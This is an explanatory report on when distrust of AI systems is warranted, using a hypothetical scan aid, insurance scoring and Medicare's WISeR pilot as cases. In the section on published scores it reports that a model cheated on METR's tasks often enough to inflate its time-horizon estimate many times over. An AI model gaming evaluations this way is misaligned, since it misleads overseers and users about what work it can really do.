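The theory behind these experiments is mostly about liars. *The value of distrust*, by Schul and his co-authors, distinguishes the risk of losing to a person from the risk of losing to a slot machine. A person may intend to mislead, so the potential victim reasons about what the deceiver expects and tries to do something else. A scan aid that misses a tumour has no expectations about the radiologist, so she gains nothing by being unpredictable.

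The theory in the same paper also covers distrust of objects, such as a car, and distrust that comes from a vague feeling that something unexpected will happen. If an unfamiliar face can change how people solve matchstick puzzles, a machine that has just made an obvious mistake could plausibly have a similar effect on its user.

Whether the change would help probably depends on the kind of error. A liar deliberately makes a false message look normal, while a chatbot can invent a scientific reference that looks real without anyone intending it. In both cases it helps to remember that a normal appearance proves little. But a chatbot's answer lacks the signs people associate with lying, such as fidgeting or a strained voice.

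Thinking of the opposite is also more useful when a system has only two possible outputs, as the scan aid does, because the opposite of a wrong output is then always right. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug, a physician who thinks "what if that's false?" still doesn't know the right dose. Even with the scan aid, thinking of the opposite doesn't tell the radiologist which 100 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong.

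In an experiment on uncertainty, *Influences of distrust (and trust) on decision making* compared people who expected a source of information to help them with people who expected it to try to harm them. The second group declined to decide more often and made more accurate decisions. This suggests that distrust can help, but neither group represents people using a machine that fails by accident. To find out whether the benefit carries over to such machines, researchers would need a third group that expects the source to make unintentional mistakes.

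In a second experiment, people who had just recalled an experience of distrust were *more* willing to take other people's advice, while those who had recalled an experience of trust tended to discount it. Recalling distrust may have made people doubt whatever they already had in mind, in this case their own opinion. If the same happens with AI, a generally suspicious mood could make people rely more on a system's advice, including its bad advice. That would be a reason to prefer distrust of a particular system to general suspicion.

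The few tests with AI advice haven't shown a benefit so far. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) told participants to be sceptical. This tended to worsen participants' performance, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the researchers' centre, TRR 318. Being told to be sceptical isn't the same as being in a distrustful state, so the result is only indirect evidence against the theory.

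Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2025) studied how a machine's mistakes affect people who have been given no such instruction. They showed participants an AI's classifications of images, some of them wrong, and estimated the participants' attentional capacity, roughly how much visual information a person can process in a given time. Capacity was lower after wrong classifications than after correct ones, but the researchers found no sign that this change helped participants judge the classifications afterwards.

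## Deciding whether a system as a whole deserves distrust

A suspicious mood can't tell a hospital whether one particular scan aid deserves distrust. For that, the hospital needs evidence about the aid, which it can gather in five steps:

1. Name the task.
2. Ask for the system's track record on that task, among people like those it will affect.
3. Find out who measured the record and how.
4. Look for known failures.
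5. Check a random sample of outputs.

The first four steps take fairly little effort, and a bad answer to one of them may make the last unnecessary. If a vendor has tested its aid only on adults, a children's hospital has no record of how the aid performs on children and can turn it down without checking any scans.

### Naming the task and the people it affects

"Should we trust this aid?" is too vague to test. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that people who trust an AI system always trust it to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The contract covers the circumstances as well as the job. For the scan aid, a contract might be to catch at least 90% of cases of one disease among adults whom family doctors refer to this hospital, and a tester could show that the aid had broken it.

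Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a system deserves distrust. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is no more accurate than a coin flip but whose errors follow a pattern. For example, such a model might give yes-or-no answers on 100 loan applications and be right for 45 of 50 applicants from one town but only 5 of 50 from another. A loan officer who knows this can follow the model for the first town, do the opposite for the second, and be right 90 times.

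A high average can also hide low accuracy for a minority. If the scan aid is right for 92% of 900 patients from the majority population and 72% of 100 patients from a minority, it is right for 828 + 72 = 900 of the 1,000, and the vendor can truthfully advertise 90%. Starke and Ienca (2022), in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, give a related case as their model of justified distrust. A patient from an ethnic minority knows that the developers trained a system only on data from other populations, so she doubts that it will diagnose her correctly.

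The share of alarms that are false depends on how common the illness is among the people tested, even when the aid works equally well on everyone. In the running example, 50 of 1,000 patients are ill and 68% of alarms are false. If a screening clinic uses the same aid where only 10 in 1,000 are ill, the aid catches 9 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so 92% of its alarms are false. A radiologist who moved from the hospital to the clinic would need to be much warier of an alarm.

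### How a published score can mislead

A vendor that tests its own product has an interest in a flattering result, so it matters who ran the test. But independent testers can also produce a misleading score. As Jacovi and colleagues point out, people who trust a system because of its test results are trusting the test. That trust assumes that the test data have correct answers and resemble the cases the system will meet, that those cases haven't changed much since the test, and that the score reflects whether the system can do the task.

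SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, failed on the first assumption. It has 500 programming problems, and a model solves a problem if its code passes automated tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

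Faulty tests lower a model's score and problems it has already seen raise it, so nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a few points. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI, a research institute, rated it "Flawed" in September 2026. OpenAI also audited another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, so a buyer who sees a score on either benchmark should read its audit first.

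The third assumption can fail even if every answer in the test data is correct. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, if successes achieved by cheating counted as failures, to over 270 hours, if they counted as successes.

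The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one. The higher figure would be doubtful even without the cheating, since METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Someone who wants to hand work to the model should prefer the figure that counts cheating as failure, because work that only appears finished is no use to them. The model also cheated often enough to move the estimate this far, which is a better reason for wariness than either number.

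### Looking for known failures

A record should include the system's failures as well as its average performance. Starke and Ienca describe "computational reliabilism", a view that Durán and Jongsma developed for opaque medical AI. It bases trust on four kinds of evidence: verification and validation of the system, tests of its robustness, the successes and failures of its earlier uses, and comparison with expert knowledge. None of this requires explaining how the system works inside.

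Starke and Ienca cite failures such as Watson for Oncology, which recommended overly aggressive treatment for some cancer patients. They use this case to warn against a tempting mistake, in which a patient checks one recommendation, finds that it agrees with the medical guidelines, and trusts the system from then on. The agreement gives her a good reason to trust that recommendation, but very little reason to trust the next one.

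Reports of failure rarely include how many times the system was used. Ten reported errors would be alarming after 100 uses but reassuring after a million, provided that users report the errors they notice. A lack of reports is weak evidence of reliability if nobody was checking for errors. Known failures are probably most useful for showing an auditor where to look. For example, a hospital that hears of missed tumours in patients with metal implants can check some of those patients' scans separately.

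Patients can rarely do any of this themselves. Starke and Ienca allow that a patient who cannot assess a system may instead rely on a regulator's approval, if it is based on suitable randomised trials. Jacovi and colleagues also count an expert's opinion as a legitimate basis for trust, though the question then becomes whether the expert deserves trust.

### Checking a sample of outputs

Suppose that a vendor claims its system gets 5% of cases wrong. The hospital checks 20 outputs at random against answers it knows to be correct. It expects to find one error but finds four, and suspects that the true rate may be 20%. If every output has the same chance *p* of being wrong, the probability of exactly 4 errors in 20 checks is

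4,845 × *p*⁴ × (1 − *p*)¹⁶.

This is the binomial formula, and 4,845 is the number of ways to choose which 4 of the 20 outputs are wrong.

| True error rate | Calculation | Probability of exactly 4 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,845 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95¹⁶ | 1.3% |
| 20% | 4,845 × 0.20⁴ × 0.80¹⁶ | 21.8% |

Finding exactly 4 errors in 20 checks is about 16 times more likely at a 20% error rate than at 5%, but the probability that the vendor is wrong also depends on what the hospital believed beforehand. Suppose the hospital thought there was a 10% chance that the error rate was 20%, and otherwise believed the vendor's claim of 5%. Out of 1,000 systems sold with that claim, it would then expect 900 to have an error rate of 5% and 100 to have an error rate of 20%. About 12 of the 900 and 22 of the 100 would make exactly 4 errors in 20 checks. So 22 of the 34 systems with this result would have the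 higher error rate, and the hospital's suspicion should rise from 10% to about 65%. If it had started at 1%, it would rise to only 14%, and if it had started at 50%, it would rise to 94%.

A quicker way to update the odds that the system is a bad one is to multiply them by 4 for each error (20% ÷ 5%) and by about 0.84 for each correct output (80% ÷ 95%). One error therefore offsets about eight correct outputs. If the hospital checks another 20 outputs and finds only one error, the probability that the system is bad falls to about 22%. Because further checks could lower the probability this much, the hospital has good reason to do them before cancelling the purchase.

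The 65% figure assumes that the true rate is either 5% or 20%. If the hospital had initially given a 10% rate a 10% chance and the vendor's claim an 80% chance, its confidence in the claim would have dropped to about 26%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate, which requires no starting beliefs, runs from about 6% to 44%. Twenty checks can cast serious doubt on a vendor's claim, but they give the hospital only a rough estimate of how bad the system is.

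The sample also has to be random. The scan aid in the running example is wrong for 10% of patients, but a radiologist who checked 20 of its alarms would find about 14 errors on average. If she checked 20 patients it had cleared, she would have an 89% chance of finding none. Someone who checks only the outputs that look odd, or a buyer who lets the vendor choose the examples, will also get a biased sample.

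#### What a clean sample allows

It is easy to infer too much from a sample with no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the error rate of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 checks without an error, the hospital can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out a rate of about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 checks about one time in 20. After only 20 clean checks, the upper limit is about 14%. To support a claim of less than one error in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 clean checks.

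The limit is much weaker for rare cases. Only about 15 of 300 random patients in the running example are ill, so even if the aid gets all 300 right, it might still miss almost one ill patient in five (18%). To lower that limit to 1%, the hospital would need 300 patients known to be ill, which means going through about 6,000 records at this rate of disease. Hospitals that can't do this can pool their results or collect old scans from patients whose illness was confirmed by later tests.

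### What makes distrust warranted

The simplest way to judge whether distrust is warranted is by whether the system is trustworthy. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) includes a two-by-two table in which distrust is warranted if the machine is untrustworthy and unwarranted if it is trustworthy. But by this standard, distrusting a bad system for a silly reason is also warranted. Starke and Ienca imagine a user who rejects an untrustworthy medical AI because he believes, without evidence, that the company's chief executive belongs to a secret cabal. He avoids the bad advice by luck, and would have rejected a good system just as firmly.

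Jacovi and colleagues judge whether distrust is warranted by its cause. Distrust is warranted if it comes from the system's inability to keep the contract, and unwarranted otherwise. Likewise, trust is warranted only if it comes from the system's ability to keep the contract. If users trust a model because it has an attractive interface, their trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, since making the model worse would not change their minds.

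This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how far people trust a system, secretly make it much better or worse, and measure their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more warranted it was. To apply the test to distrust, researchers could replace a poor scan aid with one that is always right and see whether radiologists become less wary. They would have to wait long enough for the radiologists to notice, because a careful radiologist who audited the old aid last month has no reason to change her mind immediately.

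The causal account has an awkward result for careful people who are unlucky. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each check 20 outputs from a system whose true error rate is 5%. About 16 of them will find four or more errors and become suspicious. If a 5% error rate meets the contract, no fault in the system caused their suspicion, so it is unwarranted on the causal account. But they drew a reasonable conclusion from a fair test. This report defines warranted distrust as distrust that rests on good evidence, so their distrust is warranted but mistaken.

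The causal definition suits researchers, who can alter a system and watch what happens. Someone deciding whether to use a system can't see its true error rate and can only respond to the evidence, so the evidential definition is more useful here. It also lets the 16 hospitals correct mistakes, since they can keep checking.

One bad output is usually not enough evidence to distrust a whole system. Starke and Ienca describe a well-tested system that gives dangerous advice in a particular case. The user should reject that advice, but would lose out by ignoring the system from then on.

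### Whether a reliable but unexplained system deserves distrust

Suppose a scan aid passes all five steps. Independent testers find it is right for 99% of patients like the hospital's, and the hospital confirms this with its own checks, but nobody can say how the aid reaches its outputs. Philosophers disagree about whether the radiologist should still distrust it.

#### Deferring to a better judge

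One view, which Lange (2025) calls "AI Preemptionism" in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is that if a system is a reliable enough authority, its verdict should replace the user's own reasons instead of adding to them. The argument is that if the aid has a better track record than she does, mixing in her own opinion will tend to make her decisions worse. For example, if the aid is wrong for 1 patient in 100 and she overrules it for 4, at most one of her changes can be right, so she makes at least three mistakes where the aid alone made one.

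Lange rejects the view, partly because users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. On his alternative, the user should defer to a proven authority by default but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain for which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
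- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

On this account, the radiologist may defer to the unexplained aid when none of the four conditions applies. She can often check the last condition even if nobody knows how the aid works, as long as she knows what information it receives. If it receives only the image, its output can't reflect a note in the patient's file that a surgeon has removed the organ in question.

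Lange also thinks users are justified in mistrusting a system that hasn't met the conditions for authority, for instance because its training data are opaque. But a new aid with no record justifies only a lack of trust, not distrust. If the vendor has a record but refuses to show it, the refusal is some evidence against the aid, because a vendor with good results would normally want buyers to see them.

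#### Being right too easily by luck

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that a trustworthy source must be safe as well as reliable, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. A parachute that opens on 99% of jumps is reliable, but it isn't safe if a design flaw makes it nearly fail every time. Similarly, someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, because she would have been wrong if the balls had fallen slightly differently.

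On Pritchard's view, generative AI is reliable but unsafe, meaning that its answers could easily be false. It is trained to produce text that resembles good answers, whether or not the text is true, so it can easily invent a source that doesn't exist. Since knowledge requires safety, users can't gain knowledge just by trusting the system, but they can if they also check the answer.

The parachute is a weak example because we can explain our distrust of it without mentioning safety. A 1% chance of death per jump is far too high. Pritchard says that parachutists carry a reserve to make sure that failure couldn't easily happen, but if each parachute fails independently on 1 jump in 100, the reserve also cuts the chance that both fail to 1 in 10,000.

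The lottery is a better example, since the belief that a ticket will lose is very probably true but not safe. But the example shows more about knowledge than about what to rely on. Pritchard notes that we would be appalled if someone tore up our ticket because the odds were against it. That is easy to explain without safety, because tearing up the ticket gains nothing and might cost us a fortune. If a chatbot were wrong as rarely as lottery tickets win, it would be strange to refuse its help with an ordinary question because its answers weren't knowledge.

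Human experts are also a problem for the argument. Pritchard says that experts who err are at least trying to be accurate. But a tired radiologist could easily miss a tumour however hard she tries, so trying doesn't make her safe in his sense. If we may trust her anyway, it is hard to see why a lack of safety should rule out trusting a chatbot with a better record.

Pritchard's conclusion is about chatbots, so it doesn't directly apply to the scan aid, but his standard suggests a useful test. He points out that changing an image in ways no person can see may turn a correct description into a wrong one. Testers can make such changes to scans and see whether the aid's output flips. If it often does, the aid's good record is more fragile than it looks, and the hospital can learn this without an explanation of how the aid works.

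#### Trusting while staying alert

*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"), a short philosophical position paper, holds that people should combine trust with vigilance. It adopts Nguyen's notion of trust as unquestioning reliance, and defines vigilance as a disposition to suspend that trust when signs of malfunction appear. It distinguishes vigilance from actively looking for such signs, which it considers incompatible with trust.

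A radiologist who trusts the unexplained aid until something seems wrong may miss its worst errors, because they may give no sign. In the running example, the aid clears 860 patients, of whom 5 are ill. Those 5 may look exactly like the rest, in which case nothing would prompt the radiologist to doubt the aid.

A hospital can deal with this by having the radiologist trust the aid and stay alert while a colleague checks a random sample every month, whether or not anyone has complained. On this view, the colleague doesn't trust the aid, but his checks make the radiologist's trust much more reasonable.

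#### Whether opacity is enough by itself

A more direct dispute is about whether a lack of explanation disqualifies a system, however good its record. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that some kinds of trust may require explainability but argues that the kinds suited to AI do not. According to Robertson's summary of the exchange in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron thinks a sound inductive basis can justify trust in an unexplainable system, while Ning Fan thinks opacity rules such systems out. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

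A system's good record may not predict its future performance if nobody knows what produced that record. Suppose the hospital's staff use one scanner for patients they already suspect are ill, and the aid has learned to recognise a faint mark that scanner leaves on its images. The aid would have an excellent record, but it would fail as soon as the hospital replaced the scanner. A good explanation of how the aid works might reveal this problem in advance, whereas the record would reveal it only after the aid had begun to miss patients.

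That is an advantage of explanations, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. The hospital could have found the same fault by testing the aid on scans from another machine. Explanations can also fail to help. Jacovi and colleagues argue that seeing how a model reasons supports trust only if the user understands its true reasoning and that reasoning matches what she already expects of good reasoning. A patient who can't read a scan gains little from learning which pixels mattered. Starke and Ienca also warn that explainability can serve as a cover for badly trained models.

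Opacity alone therefore seems a poor reason to distrust the aid on the kind of patient for whom it has a good record. But it does justify distrusting the aid sooner when circumstances change, because nobody can work out from the aid's design whether the change matters. When the scanner, the software or the mix of patients changes, the hospital should treat the old record as out of date and check the aid's results on a fresh sample.

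#### Who can answer for the output

Some philosophers think a record of accuracy isn't all that matters when deciding whether to trust a system. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, writes that scientists depend on one another's work and manage this through trust between people who can take responsibility for it. She argues that an AI system can't take responsibility, so scientists can only rely on it, and its opacity makes their reliance "blind". Uwe Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, quotes her requirement that someone be able, on request, to describe the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones.

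Uwe Peters agrees that science needs trust between people but denies that a system's opacity stops people from taking appropriate responsibility for it. He also says Koskinen overlooks how similar human opacity is. The comparison has some force in medicine, where an experienced radiologist may be unable to say exactly why a shadow looks suspicious, and colleagues still accept her judgment because she is usually right.

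But colleagues can ask her further questions, and she can reconsider. The hospital can take responsibility for testing and monitoring the unexplained aid and for compensating patients it harms, but nobody there can tell a particular patient why the aid raised an alarm about her scan. The aid's record among similar patients may be enough for her to decide whether to have a biopsy. To dispute the alarm, however, she needs a reason that she or her physician can examine, and a record of 99% accuracy doesn't provide one.

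## When a system works as designed and people still have reason to distrust it

A hospital and its patients mostly both want a scan aid to give the right answer. Paaßen and colleagues describe a system where the interests of a health insurer and its customer conflict. The insurer uses a score that estimates the customer's risk of many illnesses, and it raises her premium or refuses to cover her if the score is high. Independent agencies have certified the score against all kinds of requirements, but the customer would probably still distrust it, and Paaßen and colleagues think she may be right to.

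Better accuracy can leave the person being scored worse off. Suppose an insurer has one customer who will need $2,000 of care a year and another who will need $8,000. Without a score, it charges each $5,000. With a perfect score, it charges them $2,000 and $8,000, so the second customer pays $3,000 more because the score is accurate. A performance audit like the hospital's would not reassure her.

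Paaßen and colleagues give three reasons that might justify her distrust:

- The insurer makes money if it overestimates her risk, which gives her a reason for distrust even if it doesn't in fact do so.
- She can't see enough of how the score works.
- She may think that a machine should never make such an important decision.

The insurer's incentive to overcharge gives a customer reason to doubt the score itself. A certificate covers the system that the agency tested, but the insurer may update the system later and decides how much to charge for each score. Still, almost every seller would gain by overcharging, so the incentive alone is fairly weak evidence. The customer would have much less reason to worry if an agency compared the scores with customers' later illnesses every year and published the results.

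Not knowing how a scan aid works is a poor reason, on its own, to distrust one with a good record. But a user's ignorance of how a system works is more worrying when the company that has the information profits from that ignorance.

An insurance customer could believe her score is accurate and still want a person to decide her premium. Paaßen and colleagues count this as distrust because they define "healthy distrust" as a stance towards a way of using AI in its social setting. That stance is partly rational and partly emotional, and it includes the feeling that something isn't right about the practice. This seems to stretch the word "distrust". It helps to separate doubts about the score from objections to automated decisions, because the insurer can answer the doubts with evidence but can only answer the objections by changing how it decides.

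### Taking a risk and facing a danger

The insurer chose to use the score, but the customer did not. Paaßen and colleagues describe this difference using Niklas Luhmann's distinction between *risk*, which is possible damage from one's own decision, and *danger*, which is possible damage from outside. A 16th-century sailor who knows about pirates and chooses to cross the Atlantic takes a risk, while a slave forced aboard the same ship faces a danger, even though the pirates are equally likely to capture either of them.

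A professional who decides to use an AI system takes a risk, while the people affected by her decisions face a danger. Luhmann linked trust only to risk, and Paaßen and colleagues conclude that it is meaningless to expect people who are merely subject to AI decisions to trust the AI. Those people can instead criticise the institutions that use it.

In their own example, if the customer can't trust the score because she never chose it, it is unclear how she can distrust it. The working definition of distrust avoids this problem because it doesn't require her to have chosen the score.

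The distinction is still useful for working out how to help her. In Luhmann's best-known example, getting wet becomes a risk once people can buy umbrellas, because anyone who leaves home without one has made a decision. Likewise, a customer who can easily switch to an insurer that doesn't use the score takes a risk by staying, while a customer with no alternative faces a danger. Telling the second customer to be more careful is useless unless someone also gives her an alternative or a way to appeal.

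### What a distrust relies on

People can't doubt everything at once, so anyone who doubts one thing has to rely on something else. Paaßen and colleagues take this point from Ludwig Wittgenstein and apply it to AI. A physician who rejects an AI's diagnosis trusts her own experience with the disease. A computer scientist with no medical training might rely on his knowledge of software to reject the same diagnosis after noticing an artefact in the image. Someone else might rely on news reports that similar systems discriminate.

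We can therefore test whether a person's distrust is well founded by asking what they are relying on as its basis. Paaßen and colleagues require that the basis have some relation to what the technology does or is meant to do. This excludes the user who believed in the secret cabal, but it is too weak to exclude a false rumour that the score adds ten years to everyone's age, because that rumour is also about what the score does. They mention in passing that people need a "trustworthy basis", and the test works much better if that is also required.

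Here is how the insurance customer might apply it:

| What she relies on | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Her medical file, which shows that the score counted an illness she never had | Rejecting this score |
| A careful study which found that the same score overrates people from her district | Asking for a review of her case |
| The insurer's profit from high scores | Checking, but not concluding that the score is wrong |
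| A neighbour's guess that the score is random | Very little |

### Distrusting a system that distrusts you

The NarxCare patient has another reason to be wary, because a high score suggests that she may be lying about her pain. In *Humble Machines*, Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue that much public distrust of AI begins this way. People tend to distrust those who distrust them, and when a system refuses someone a loan or a benefit, the refusal implies that the person can't be trusted.

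People can have reason to distrust a system even when its calculations are correct. Suppose a bank loses nine times as much when a borrower defaults as when it turns away someone who would have repaid. It does best by lending only to people who are more than 90% likely to repay, since 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90%. If 100 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying, the bank refuses all of them. Its estimates are correct, but about 85 people who would have repaid learn that the bank considers them too risky.

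The bank will not notice those 85, because people who never get a loan can't show that they would have repaid it. Knowles and colleagues add that an operator who already believes most applicants are cheats will read a high refusal rate as proof that the system works. In Indiana, an automated welfare system that officials built to cut costs removed thousands of people who were entitled to help and who were told they had failed to cooperate.

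They propose that operators give more weight to the harm of wrongly distrusting someone. If counting that harm tripled the cost of a wrong refusal, the bank's threshold would fall to 75% (9 ÷ 12) and all 100 applicants would get their loans. Operators could also pass borderline cases to a person, or accept some of them at random to see how they turn out.

Knowles and colleagues present this as a new theory and don't test whether feeling distrusted is what makes people distrust AI. Human loan officers also turn away reliable people, so the theory has to explain why people would mind a machine's refusal more. Part of the answer may be that a low credit score can also make it harder to rent a flat or get a job, whereas one loan officer's bad impression usually stays in one bank. The theory predicts that people will be less wary of a scan aid, which doesn't judge their honesty, than of a benefits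 system with the same error rate, and researchers could test that fairly easily.

### A case from Medicare

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older Americans, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that CMS pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, whereas it pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews.

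A patient wants treatment that will help her, while the company earns money when it refuses a request and the refusal stands. This closely resembles the insurance example, except that the facts are public.

CMS saw the problem and added safeguards, which its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company gets nothing for a refusal that is later overturned. CMS also audits the companies and pays less to those that are slow or inaccurate.

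These safeguards answer part of the worry, but two are weaker than they sound. Records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS show that a low quality score cuts a company's pay by only 5–10% (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that nobody can appeal a refusal until the doctor has performed the treatment and submitted a claim. A doctor who won't go ahead without knowing whether Medicare will pay can only resubmit the request.

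Suppose, using invented figures, that a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands. If it correctly refuses 1,000 requests, it earns $100,000. If it also wrongly refuses 200 requests and doctors get 50 of those refusals overturned, CMS pays it for 1,150. Even if CMS cuts every payment by 10% as a result, the company earns $103,500. With that cut, the wrong refusals stop being profitable only if doctors get at least 89 of the 200 overturned. This calculation leaves out the company's cost of handling resubmissions and CMS's power to withhold payment or end the contract.

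#### What the evidence supports

The records don't show whether the companies act on this incentive. According to EFF, two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Refusals could be this common because the incentive distorted decisions or because many requests failed Medicare's rules.

HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to their earlier level. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said the team can't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

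Many of the complaints are about ordinary failures, which patients would have reason to complain about however CMS paid the companies. Requests sat unanswered for weeks, in one case for 83 days, because the companies' software and procedures weren't ready. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was fully working, a policy that would favour patients if followed.

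#### Applying the account

Under WISeR, the doctor can either ask for approval first or treat the patient and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Either way she takes a risk in Luhmann's sense, because the decision is hers. Her patient mostly faces what Luhmann calls a danger, since he chose neither the company nor the payment rule.

He can base his distrust of a refusal on that payment rule. The rule easily passes the test because CMS has published it and it bears directly on the decision he doubts. It gives him a good reason to have the refusal checked, though it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

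He might go further and trust his doctor's view that he needs the treatment. She knows his condition, but she also has a financial interest. AcademyHealth and Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, strongly criticise WISeR but acknowledge the argument behind it, that paying doctors for each service can encourage them to order more. If he relies only on her word, he is trusting one interested party over another. He would have firmer grounds for his distrust if she could show him that his case meets Medicare's written criteria.

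Some people object to the AI itself. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026), a urology resident says she doesn't want "some AI program" determining whether her patient deserves treatment. CMS can reply that a clinician reviews every refusal, though EFF notes that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. But the conflict of interest would remain without the AI, because a company that used only human reviewers would still earn more by refusing more treatment. In this case, the payment rule seems a better reason for distrust than the software.

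### Objections to healthy distrust

#### Whether the concept is new

Paaßen and colleagues admit that healthy distrust overlaps with scepticism, vigilance and appropriate trust, but argue that these older concepts leave out emotion, power and people's wish to assert their autonomy. Peters, a psychologist who co-wrote *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, explains the name in his 2025 dissertation, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that it would not have been wrong to call for "appropriate trust and distrust", but that he and Visser chose "healthy" to counter the bad reputation of distrust.

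Peters gives appropriate trust a better name and also widens its scope. Work on appropriate trust is mostly about individual outputs. Peters also wants people to question whether AI should be used for a task at all, and the insurance customer needs to ask that question more than she needs help spotting errors.

Healthy distrust is still hard to measure. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, tested visual attention as an indicator and concluded that it has limited potential. Until researchers find a better measure, they can't easily tell whether training or explanations produce healthy distrust or just more distrust.

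#### Lost benefits

Distrust can also delay systems that would help people. Paaßen and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over their distrust. In its call for companies to run WISeR, CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending. If most of the refused treatments were useless, stopping the programme would waste money and expose patients to procedures they don't need.

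Paaßen and colleagues answer that the delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI. They point to past discrimination, surveillance and data theft, and argue that people need time to learn about a proposed use before deciding on it. The history justifies some caution, but a list of harms doesn't show how often AI systems cause harm or how much good other systems did. Delaying the scan aid by a year could lead to deaths if nobody else would have identified the patients it finds.

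Their reply is much stronger when a delay is short and provides information, as seems to have been the case with WISeR. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, the health policy research group KFF expected only a modest impact in the first year, partly because few patients use the services involved. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that it hadn't had time to test its system fully with doctors. A few months' delay would probably have done little harm and might have prevented some of the long waits.

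#### Who is able to distrust

The most serious objection is that many people can't form well-founded distrust or act on it. Paaßen and colleagues accept most of this. Companies keep their systems secret, and few people have the time or training to study them. White users may never notice a racial bias that other users face every day. Even people with good reasons for distrust may have to accept a result because their employer's rules or a welfare application requires it.

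They answer that individual distrust often isn't enough and that institutions and regulators also have to act. This is more a concession than a rebuttal, but it seems right. The public learned how little a low quality score costs a WISeR company only through a lawsuit and about 1,000 pages of records, and a patient in pain could hardly have found that out alone.

Individual complaints can still matter if they reach someone with the power to act on them. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS wrote to Virtix in March 2026 after several providers complained. One complaint would have given CMS little evidence about whether Virtix was refusing too much, but together they led it to question the company's "denial patterns".

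## Deciding whether to doubt a particular output

Even a system that deserves trust overall is sometimes wrong, and a radiologist who wants to catch its errors needs signs that are more common with wrong outputs than with right ones. An output may conflict with what she already knows, or concern a patient unlike those the system was tested on. The system may also report low confidence, give different answers to the same question, or provide an explanation showing that it relied on something irrelevant.

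### Conflict with one's own evidence

Suppose the aid clears two patients. One is an average patient, who had a 5% chance of disease before the scan. The other has symptoms that had already led her physician to put the chance at 20%. If *p* is the chance before the scan, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a cleared patient is ill as

(*p* × 0.1) ÷ (*p* × 0.1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.9).

Here 0.1 is the share of ill patients the aid misses, and 0.9 is the share of healthy patients it clears. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy patients.

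| | Average patients | Patients with these symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 50 | 200 |
| Ill but cleared | 5 | 20 |
| Healthy and cleared | 855 | 720 |
| Chance that a cleared patient is ill | 5 ÷ 860 = 0.58% | 20 ÷ 740 = 2.7% |

After the same clear result, the patient with symptoms is almost five times as likely to be ill as the average patient. If sending an ill patient home is 100 times as bad as treating a healthy one, the physician should accept the clear result for the average patient but not for her. He still shouldn't ignore her scan, because it cut her risk from 20% to 2.7%.

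The calculation assumes that the aid's error rates are the same for both patients. If her symptoms usually come with large tumours, and the aid detects 97% of those, her risk after a clear result is 0.8%. If they come with a rare form of the disease that the aid detects 70% of the time, her risk is 7.7%. And if the software already accounts for her symptoms, the physician would be counting them twice.

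This sign misses every error that the user has no evidence about, such as a clear result for an ill patient without symptoms.

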